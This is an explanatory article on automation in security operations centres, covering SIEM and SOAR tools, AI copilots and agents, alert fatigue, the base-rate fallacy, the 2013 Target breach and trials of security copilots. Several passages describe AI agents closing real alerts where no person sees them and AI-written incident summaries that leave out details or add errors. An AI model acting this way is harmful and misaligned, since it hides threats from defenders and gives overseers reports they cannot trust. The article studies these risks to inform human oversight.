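# Excessive automation in security operations: alert blindness, over-reliance, deskilling and where to draw the line

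## What does a security operations centre do, and how much of it is automated?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for intrusions and respond to attacks. Companies, universities and government agencies run SOCs, and many organisations rent the service from an outside provider. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes the core work as sorting, analysing and responding to incidents. It also covers related jobs such as studying likely attackers and maintaining the tools.

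Software has always done part of this work, since nobody could read the logs of even a mid-sized company by eye. It now does more of the judging too. By late 2026 AI systems investigate alerts and reach verdicts on them, and in some SOCs they lock accounts with no person involved. Automation is excessive when it leaves the organisation worse defended than it would be if people had kept more of the work. Following one alert from start to finish is the easiest way to see who does what, which helps explain how that could happen.

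### One suspicious login

Suppose an accountant in Leeds signs in to the company's email at 9:02 a.m., and at 9:40 someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo with the right password. The email service logs the account, time, network address and device for each sign-in, but nobody has noticed anything yet.

The lines go to the SIEM (security information and event management), a platform that collects logs from across the organisation and runs rules over them. Much of this work is tedious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance for people setting up these systems, notes that one source may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", and that timestamps from different time zones need to be reconciled. For this login, a rule that compares sign-in times will give wrong results if one log uses Brazilian time and the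 SIEM isn't set up to account for it.

An engineer on the security team has written such a rule, which raises an alert when one account signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Nobody can travel the more than 9,000 kilometres from Leeds to São Paulo in 38 minutes, so the rule fires and the SIEM produces an alert, a notice that some activity may be malicious. The alert joins a long queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioner reports that large companies' SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds or thousands of detection rules.

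A person, traditionally a junior analyst, now looks at the alert. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each one is harmless, needs investigation or needs action. Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes up, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no rule has caught, and Tier 4 manages the centre. For the login, the Tier 1 analyst checks whether the accountant is travelling, whether the company's own remote-access service could make a laptop in Leeds appear to be in Brazil, and whether the device is familiar. Usually the explanation is innocent, and the analyst closes the alert as a false positive, a harmless event that the tool flagged as malicious.

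This time there is no innocent explanation, so the alert goes up to Tier 2. The investigator there needs to find out which messages the intruder opened, whether they set the mailbox to forward copies elsewhere, and whether the same address has accessed or tried to access other accounts. The accountant's laptop also needs checking, in case malware on it stole the password. Investigators do this with endpoint detection and response (EDR), a small program on each computer that records what runs there and can disconnect the machine from the network. (Security staff also call this program an agent, but it is unrelated to the AI agents discussed below.) In *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for such investigations, an investigation took roughly 75 minutes on average.

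The last step is containment. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs a playbook, a predefined sequence of steps that ends every open session on the account, disables the account and blocks the Brazilian address. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as typical automatic responses. It also advises most organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team not to adopt SOAR yet.

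Real alerts do not always take this route. Many start on a laptop rather than in the SIEM, and many others start with a report from a person. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the yearly survey by the training organisation SANS, 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

Most SOCs are also too small for the four-tier structure. In the previous year's edition, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common size of a fully staffed SOC was two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs ran around the clock. Staffing one position for all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four people working 40 hours each. A team of ten covering every hour without outside help could therefore keep about two people on shift, too few to spend 75 minutes on every alert. Some organisations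 use a contractor for the night shift, and nearly all automate some of the work.

### Rules, copilots and agents

The travel rule and the containment playbook are both rule-based automation, meaning the software follows instructions somebody wrote in advance. It responds to the same login in the same way every time, and when it goes wrong an engineer can find the line at fault. It can fail in cases nobody foresaw, such as an attacker renting a server in Leeds before signing in.

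A copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions, summarises or recommends while the analyst decides. It usually runs on a large language model, a type of AI that generates text. The analyst might ask whether an accountant has ever signed in from South America and receive a short paragraph with a suggested verdict. Nothing happens to the account until the analyst acts.

An agent is a language model with access to tools, as Habibzadeh and colleagues explain, that carries out several steps of an investigation or response by itself. Given the login alert, an agent can query the SIEM, read the travel calendar, pull the laptop's history from the EDR system and write up a verdict. It can then disable the account if its owners permit it. Vendors sell agents for this kind of case. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes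 one from July 2026 that automatically contains attacks on accounts in Microsoft and Google services when its confidence is high.

In practice the categories blend. Tim Leehealy, co-founder of the agent vendor Strike48, told Infosecurity Magazine that a single long prompt telling a model to act like a Tier 1 analyst breaks down on a real alert queue. He said the teams that reach autonomy split the work into narrow jobs and put fixed, rule-like steps around the model.

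### Four stages, each automated more or less

Because they blend, the word "agent" on a product is a poor guide to which decisions people have given up. Human factors research older than any of these products offers a better description. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The table applies their model to the login.

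| Stage | The suspicious login | Mostly by hand | Mostly by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding the sign-in records, the travel plans and the laptop's history | An analyst opens each system and copies the records out | The SIEM holds the logs and an agent fetches the rest |
| Analysing it | Working out whether the accountant could have made both sign-ins | An analyst compares times and places | A rule computes the distance and a model estimates the chance of a break-in |
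| Choosing an action | Close the alert, keep watching, or lock the account | An analyst weighs the options | An agent picks one |
| Carrying it out | Ending sessions and disabling the account | An administrator changes each setting | A playbook does it in seconds |

They rated the degree of automation on a ten-step scale that Sheridan had devised earlier with William Verplank. The scale fits the choice of action best. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, and at step 5 it carries out that suggestion if a person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At step 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

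A SOC can therefore be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at the next. A classic SOAR installation automatically gathers data and contains the attack, but an analyst must approve the containment first. Adding a copilot automates more of the second and third stages, analysis and decision-making, but the analyst still gives the approval. Parasuraman and colleagues built the model to help designers decide what to automate, and wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who approves containment has a different job from one who used to collect the logs, and may come to know less about what is in them.

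The industry's marketing terms *in the loop* and *on the loop* fit onto the same scale. A human is in the loop when the action waits for a person's approval (step 5 or lower), and on the loop when the software acts by itself while a person watches and can veto or reverse its actions (roughly steps 6 and 7).

Vendors use the first phrase loosely. Foresite's *As Enterprises Rush to Autonomous Security* (2026), a press release from a company that runs SOCs for others, promises that a named analyst reviews and authorises every autonomous investigation before any response. It also advertises automated response in under 15 seconds. Both can be true if minor actions don't need the analyst's approval, or if the analyst is very quick, but approval within a few seconds is a different safeguard from a ten-minute review.

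A larger gap in the idea is that approval steps guard against wrong actions, but the most common outcome of triage is no action. If an agent judges the São Paulo login harmless and closes the alert before anyone reads it, no one is asked to approve anything. Under a *resolve-benign protocol*, the agent closes items it judges harmless without a person seeing them. A SOC can run such a protocol and still describe itself, accurately enough, as keeping humans in the loop.

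### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US for a report on the second half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 74% had deployed AI agents in their SOC and 49% used them for several purposes. Only 30% of teams let agents act with high or full autonomy, while 23% let them act within defined boundaries and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. The poll also found that 42% of respondents were retraining junior (Tier 1) analysts to supervise agents.

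Strike48 also asked what an agent would need before these leaders would trust it to act alone. The five most common answers were:

- a record of accurate results, built up on their own systems (57%)
- a complete log of what the agent did and which data it relied on (53%)
- limits built into the software, so that the agent cannot overstep them even if it ignores its instructions (46%)
- a clearly drawn remit for each agent (44%)
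- a dependable way to reverse whatever it does (40%)

The last three mostly limit the damage from actions the agent takes. They help less when it wrongly closes an alert, because an analyst can unlock an account in a minute but won't think to reopen an alert if nobody has noticed that it was closed.

The 74% warrants some caution because Strike48 sells a platform for AI agents and paid for the survey itself. The reported rise from 36% in May warrants more. The May figure, in Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), came from a separate group of only 100 leaders and counted organisations with agents in production for a single use case. Adoption may well have grown quickly over the summer, but the two figures come from different samples and apparently different questions, so they cannot show that it doubled.

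Other surveys give widely varying figures. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, found that 25% of security teams were actively using agentic AI for defence and another 20% were running closed pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Prophet Security found AI in use at 40% of SOCs, and the analyst firm Omdia, in the update that Foresite publicised, put agentic AI adoption at 52%. Part of the variation must come from how respondents understand the word "agentic". In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 67% of respondents reported agentic AI in their security tools, but Darktrace, which sells such tools, warned that some respondents may be misidentifying what they own.

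SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) page reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have built it into a defined workflow. The full report by Crowley adds that 43% use these tools outside any defined workflow. In practice, this often means that individual analysts consult a model on their own initiative, with no agreed way to check the answer. The 444 respondents were individuals, so "79% of SOCs" is imprecise, and machine learning includes tools much older than agents. Outside companies paid for the survey. Horizon3.ai appears as sponsor in its copy of the report, and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) page also claims sponsorship. SANS itself sells training, so it may benefit from a report that urges SOCs to train their analysts to check AI output. Still, none of these interests gives an obvious reason to exaggerate the 43%.

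The surveys agree more on autonomy than on adoption. Darktrace found that 14% of security professionals let AI act independently, 70% required human approval and 13% allowed recommendations only. High autonomy was reported by 18% of chief information security officers, but by 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the tools. Strike48 surveyed leaders, which may partly explain its higher figure. In Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026), another vendor's survey, 53% of organisations across four countries favoured keeping a human in the loop. Among British organisations, 13% used fully autonomous AI, the lowest share of the four countries.

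Much of the work is still manual. IT Pro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports a finding by the network-security company ExtraHop that 68% of detections still need a person to resolve them, with investigation the most manual stage. It also reports that analysts spend 68% of their day on triage and data gathering and 44% on proactive work. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the general finding is consistent with the other surveys. By late 2026, most SOCs have some AI, a minority let it act alone, and many have not decided who checks it.

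### Four ways it can go wrong

The São Paulo login can end badly in four ways. The analyst can miss the alert because there are too many others or because software closed it out of sight. The analyst can over-rely on the machine, accepting its verdict of "harmless" without opening the logs that would have shown otherwise. Deskilling happens more slowly. After some years in which agents did the investigating, the analyst may no longer know how to check the verdict, or may never have learned. Finally, an automatic action can itself do the harm, as when a playbook locks the account on the morning the company has to run its payroll, even though the accountant really was in São Paulo.

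## Why do analysts stop noticing alerts?

The alert about the São Paulo login joins a queue in which nearly everything else is harmless. This happens even when every tool works well, because attacks make up a tiny share of network activity. The proportion of events or alerts that are malicious is called the base rate, and when it is low enough, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Analysts who deal with false alarms all day take longer over each alert, and under some conditions they miss more of the real ones.

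### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small site with a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 records of activity a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records are malicious and 999,980 are harmless.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 true alerts (0.99 × 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,980). Of roughly 1,020 alerts, 2% are real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

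P(attack | alert) = (0.00002 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

Many people hear "99% accurate" and assume that 99% of the alerts are right, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The table shows how the same site's alerts change with the detector.

| Malicious records caught | Harmless records flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% |
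| 99% | 0.1% | 1,020 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,020 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 120 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 30 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 24 | 58% |

Going from 99% detection to perfect detection changes almost nothing, since there are only 20 malicious records to find. The false alerts come from a pool 50,000 times larger, so the share of that pool which the detector flags decides what the queue looks like. A detector that misses 30% of malicious records but rarely flags a harmless one produces a far cleaner queue than one that misses nothing and flags one harmless record in a thousand. (It also misses 30% of malicious records, which is a poor bargain if nothing else catches them.)

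At the 75 minutes per investigation reported in Prophet Security's survey, 1,020 alerts would take 1,275 hours, or a full working day for about 160 people. Grouping related records into one alert reduces the workload. If every ten records become one event, the site has about 100 false alerts and two real ones, which one or two people could at least look at. But still only 2% of the alerts are real, and Axelsson expected that with so few real ones, the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms even if there was time to check them all.

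In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) repeated the calculation for a large network, assuming 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, a figure from 2011, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. That produces about 443,000 false positives an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift. No SOC reads its traffic packet by packet, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for tools that examine whole sessions. The calculation mainly shows that a detector can be useless in operation even if its error rate looks acceptable in a research paper.

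Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different formulas. The detector in the worked example flags 0.1% of harmless records, and 98% of its alerts are false. A vendor could correctly advertise a false alarm rate of 0.1% while the customer's analysts correctly complain about one of 98%.

Measurements from a working SOC suggest that Axelsson's 2% may be too high. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC logged between 2018 and 2022. The SOC protects an American supercomputing centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users (Yang, 2024, conference slides). According to a summary by Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. However, an open research network probably attracts more failed attempts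 and odd traffic than a typical company does.

### What "99% false positives" means

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming.

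The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still has to look at them. This is one person's estimate for one SOC, not a measurement. Figures from other participants varied widely. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

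The interviewees also used "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the tool is wrong. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. Every sale triggered the rule for database attacks, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real ones. In other cases the tool is right, but the organisation accepts what it found. A rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire all day at a company that knowingly runs old Java. Some practitioners call this a benign trigger. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure does not mean that security tools are wrong 99% of the time.

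A more precise rule would fix the furniture problem but not the Java alerts, because the Java rule already works as intended. Someone has to keep track of what the company has decided to tolerate, which is harder for the many SOCs that monitor other organisations' networks under contract.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers who answered, was low visibility, meaning that the SOC does not know which devices are on the network or how they connect.

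Neither sample was random. Kokulu and colleagues recruited through contacts and referrals, while Alahmadi and colleagues went through senior managers. Differing definitions of a false positive are a likelier explanation for the weaker complaints in the earlier study than its inclusion of managers, who don't triage alerts. Someone who counts only the tool's own errors will report far fewer false positives than someone who counts every benign trigger. Managers in the earlier study raised false positives slightly more often than analysts did (two of ten against one of eight), so including them is unlikely to have diluted the complaints.

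Alahmadi's interviewees said that judging an alert depends on knowing the environment, and Kokulu's said they often lack that knowledge. An analyst who knows that a server belongs to the test team can dismiss its alerts in seconds. Without knowing this, the analyst has to open several systems and perhaps phone a colleague. The effort of ruling out each false alarm may therefore matter as much as the number of false alarms.

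### What a stream of false alarms does to people

The best-known result is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond less to the next one. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews the laboratory work behind it. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms. When people had no way to check an alarm, they tended to either obey every one or ignore every one.

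Matching the response rate to the alerts' reliability works badly when real alarms are rare. An analyst who acted on a random 2% of alerts would act on only 2% of the real ones. Analysts don't pick at random, but skipping alerts can feel safe because someone who closed all 1,020 unread would be right 98% of the time. Analysts who pass suspicious cases to another team often never hear how they ended, so little corrects the habit.

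Attention also fades with time. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 24 volunteers at an American air force base. Each watched a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. The list updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of updates contained a match, with six people in each of the four combinations.

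Average detection fell from about 80% in the first ten minutes to 69% in the last ten. People caught 89% of matches at the slow pace and 66% at the fast one. The group with rare matches and a fast-moving list did worst, catching 60% at the start and 44% by the end. At the slow pace, rarity made almost no difference on average, which suggests that workload and rarity do most harm together, although that interaction fell just short of statistical significance. The groups were tiny, and software could have done the matching perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. Real SOC work is more varied, lasts far longer than 40 minutes and has far fewer real signals than one in twenty.

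People can miss things simply because they are rare, even without time pressure. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research showing it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

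Researchers have more than one explanation for why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in criterion, meaning that searchers who rarely find anything come to require more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses among their 60 participants to drifting attention. The first explanation suggests better feedback as a remedy, and the second suggests shorter spells of work.

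Reading a login record differs from looking for a shape in a picture, and practitioners do reasonably well when judging their own organisation's alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of one SOC on real alarms from that SOC. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify the decision correctly. They may have been recognising familiar patterns more than reasoning from the evidence. That is quick and usually works, but it protects less well against an attack that resembles a familiar false alarm.

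### Two experiments on the queue itself

Few experiments have shown people security alerts and varied how many were false. Roden and Layman (2020) built a web application for this purpose, which they describe in *Cry Wolf*. Its alerts are the same type as the São Paulo alert. Each lists the two cities, the successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN, which can make someone appear to be in another country. A playbook gives typical travel times and explains how to weigh the evidence.

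Roden and Layman used it for a single experiment in 2019, and the 2023 paper gives the full account. They analysed results from 51 volunteers recruited through computing courses and the IT security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each volunteer judged 50 alerts without feedback. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the volunteers, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other 26.

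| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that the volunteer escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% is again due to the base rate, though Layman and Roden treat it as a decline in the analysts' performance. An analyst who escalates 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones will, with 25 of each, escalate 20 real and 5 false, so 80% of the escalations are real. With 7 real alerts and 43 false, the same analyst will escalate about 6 real and 9 false, and the share drops to 39% with no change in judgement. The time taken is better evidence of an effect on people. Volunteers in the 86% group took about 40% longer, perhaps because they had seen too few real alerts to learn what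 one looks like.

The volunteers did not miss significantly more real alerts when most alerts were false. This is only weak evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect. Nobody worked for more than an hour, and the 86% group had only seven real alerts, so one miss moved a person's score by 14 percentage points. The 86% share of false alerts was also well below the 98% in Axelsson's example. Layman and Roden point to an earlier email experiment in which detection did fall as attacks became rarer, and suggest that detection may suffer only when real alerts are very rare. The volunteers also had to open and judge every alert, so nobody could overlook one.

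In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues had 124 master's students, in 63 small groups, act as Tier 1 analysts for 50 minutes on a copy of a university's SOC. They replayed recorded traffic and injected two attacks that the students could overlook. One, modelled on the Mirai malware, set off several urgent alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off a single alert.

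About half the groups used the detection software's default rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, mainly ones that report policy violations the university did not care about, such as the use of chat software. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules, so all the groups had the same evidence of the attacks.

The trimmed rules made no detectable difference for Mirai. But groups using them had three times the odds of reporting the Exim attack, which raised a single alert, and more than eight times the odds of reporting both attacks. These ratios are uncertain because there were so few groups. Still, clutter hid the attack that left one trace but not the one that left many, as one would expect if the difficulty is in noticing alerts. The students in *Cry Wolf* coped with false alerts when they had to judge each one, whereas those in *SAIBERSOC* had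 to find the alert first. The students also knew that at least one attack was coming, which analysts normally do not.

### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target's tools had raised alerts about the attackers' malware before the card data left the network. Senate Commerce Committee staff pieced the events together from press reports and outside analyses in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), as Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

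The attackers got into Target's network on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed the program that would send the card data out, and a FireEye detection system raised an alert about the same server. It raised more alerts on 2 December, when the attackers installed updated versions of the program and began removing data. They continued for about two weeks, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably so that the traffic would blend in with the working day. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice called.

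Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the FireEye alert and passed it to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. The reason is not publicly known. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave analysts very little information. The committee's staff suggested that analysts could have taken it for a false positive if the system alarmed frequently, but did not say how often it did. The Target case is therefore consistent with alert blindness but does not prove it. The breach at the department store Neiman Marcus may be a clearer case, because staff there dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014).

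The FireEye system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the system wrongly flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. False positives may have led people to discount the alerts, and they had already led customers to disable the automatic response, which did not depend on anyone noticing an alert.

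### Automation adds alerts and takes them away

Ndichu and colleagues point out that each layer of security tooling produces its own stream of alerts. An organisation that buys a better endpoint tool and a better network monitor may get two alerts about one event. In a FireEye survey cited by Erbacher, 64% of alerts at large companies were redundant. New tools can also trigger alerts in the old ones. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a security tool colleagues had installed without telling the SOC.

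Ready-made detection rules are another source of false positives, because vendors write them without knowing what is normal at each customer. In a 2026 survey of 307 practitioners by SANS and the vendor Anvilogic, 66% of false positives came from vendor-provided rules. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, cites the figure in a marketing article, *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*.

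The result is more alerts than anyone can read. Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts, found in a 2026 survey that SOCs never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. The company has an interest in reporting a large backlog, and many of those alerts are probably trivial ones that nobody meant to open. But a large backlog is plausible, because some respondents in Alahmadi's survey received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts, or over 5,000 each. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, an analyst gets through 96 in an eight-hour shift.

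Analysts under pressure thin the queue by writing blanket rules that suppress a whole type of alert, or by opening only the alerts that a tool has rated severe. Ndichu and colleagues warn that both habits create blind spots that attackers can use. A manager whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said that it would be possible to eliminate all the false positives, but only by missing some real attacks. *SAIBERSOC* shows suppression under the best conditions, because Rosso and colleagues knew in advance, as a working SOC never does, that the rules they switched off had nothing to do with the attacks they injected.

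The effect of automation also depends on what it removes. Filtering out harmless alerts raises the base rate of real alerts in the queue, which makes them easier to spot. Automatically blocking obvious attacks lowers the base rate, because those attacks no longer reach the analyst while the harmless alerts still do. Blocking them is clearly worth doing, but the attacks left for analysts to find are rarer and subtler, and analysts are likely to miss a larger share of them.

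AI agents are meant to filter alerts more selectively than a blanket rule does. Suppose an agent works through Axelsson's 1,020 alerts under a resolve-benign protocol and closes 95% of the false ones, but also 5% of the real ones. The analysts receive 69 alerts, of which 19 are real, so the share of real alerts in their queue rises from 2% to 28%. But the agent also closed one real alert, which is now among 951 closed alerts. That is a base rate of about 0.1%, far lower than in the original queue, and nobody will look for the missed alert unless the SOC samples its closed alerts.

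Wrongly closing one of an intrusion's ten alerts might not matter, because the other nine would still reach the analysts. But alerts from the same intrusion often look alike, and an agent that misjudges one may well misjudge them all. It would then close all ten real alerts and hide one of the two intrusions completely, while still judging 94% of the day's alerts correctly.

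## How much do copilots improve analysts' work?

A copilot leaves the verdict to the analyst, so its value depends on how well they perform together. In nearly every trial, people with an AI assistant finished sooner than people without one, and in most they also gave more correct answers. But companies that sell the assistants ran or supported most of these trials, and few could show what analysts do when the assistant is wrong.

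### Faster work, poorer records

*Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) reports the first hands-on test of SOAR platforms, the tools that run playbooks. The test did not involve language-model copilots. Twenty-four people, 21 of them from US Navy SOCs, investigated staged incidents on a simulated network, with and without six commercial products. The Navy paid for the test and offered $750,000 to the winning vendor.

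One task was to fetch a suspicious file, look it up on VirusTotal (a website that checks files against many antivirus engines) and record whether it was malicious. This took about 15 minutes by hand but was almost instantaneous with the tools. No tool made investigations slower on average, and four of the six reduced how often people had to switch between windows.

However, all six tools led to less accurate tickets than working by hand. A ticket is the written record of an investigation, and whoever picks up the case next relies on it. The tools filled in tickets automatically, but the same product might complete a field in one investigation and leave it blank in another. Participants using a tool did not make up for these gaps by hand. Those without one had to fill in everything themselves, which took longer but produced the fullest records. Bridges and colleagues thought that more configuration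 would fix many of the tools' faults, since most vendors had spent only two to four hours customising their product.

Some failures were also hard to see. When the researchers cut the internet connection, one tool ran its playbook to the end and produced a wrong result, and another stalled without an error message.

Participants tended to do slightly worse with the tools they liked more, and the fastest tool was not a favourite. Before the test, they named automation as the feature they most wanted, but afterwards several worried about having too much of it. One said, "We need to review tickets before closing it out."

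### Laboratory trials of AI assistants

Microsoft tested its Security Copilot in two randomised trials, giving the tool to participants chosen at random so that the groups should otherwise be alike. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the trials, the first with 149 novices who had basic IT skills and the second with 147 security professionals. Participants investigated a ransomware attack and an email fraud, answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

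| Average score | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without | Professionals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions (of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Explaining scripts (of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Facts of the incident (of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Choosing a response (of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Key facts in the written summary (of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

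(The parts do not add up to the totals, perhaps because some people left sections blank.)

With Copilot, novices scored 35% higher and professionals 7%. On the multiple-choice questions, almost all of the professionals' gain came from help with scripts. Novices with Copilot scored about as well as professionals with it, and better than professionals without it. This is attractive to managers who struggle to hire, but the test was too short to show whether the novices were learning the job.

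Edelman and colleagues also reported that Copilot made novices 26% faster and professionals 23% faster. These figures are adjusted for accuracy, because many novices without Copilot finished quickly by giving up and guessing. The researchers estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. In measured time, novices without Copilot took only about five minutes longer, but novices who had used it thought it had saved them 38 minutes. Professionals took 26% longer to choose a response with Copilot, possibly because this was the shortest task and Copilot often needed more than 20 seconds to open.

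The researchers acknowledged that they had built the tasks around what Copilot does well. Analysts in the trial were told which script to explain, so they did not first have to notice that a script mattered, as they would at work.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) ran a similar trial for Microsoft in a related job, managing accounts and devices. They hired 181 freelancers through Upwork for about two hours each. Roughly half had a year or less of experience managing devices. Copilot users scored 34.53% higher and, at equal accuracy, took 29.79% less time.

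More than half of the gain in accuracy came from questions that people answered in their own words, where Copilot users included 55% of the key facts and the others 22%. On multiple-choice questions, the average rose only from 1.80 to 2.01 out of 4, which could be chance. Pay depended on both speed and accuracy, with $130 for the top tenth and $70 for an honest effort outside the top 30%, so double-checking a plausible answer risked losing money unless the answer turned out to be wrong. Microsoft researchers have since run trials of agents too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports one with 162 identity administrators, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports another on sorting suspected phishing emails.

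Copilots appear to help most with written answers, but the scoring of those answers is also the weakest. In both Microsoft trials, a language model graded them by checking for a list of key facts. Edelman and colleagues state that they did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with ten true facts and three invented ones would have scored the same for content as one with only the ten true facts.

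There is reason to worry that copilots will make things up. Kramer and colleagues tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those analysts wrote with its help could take less effort and read better.

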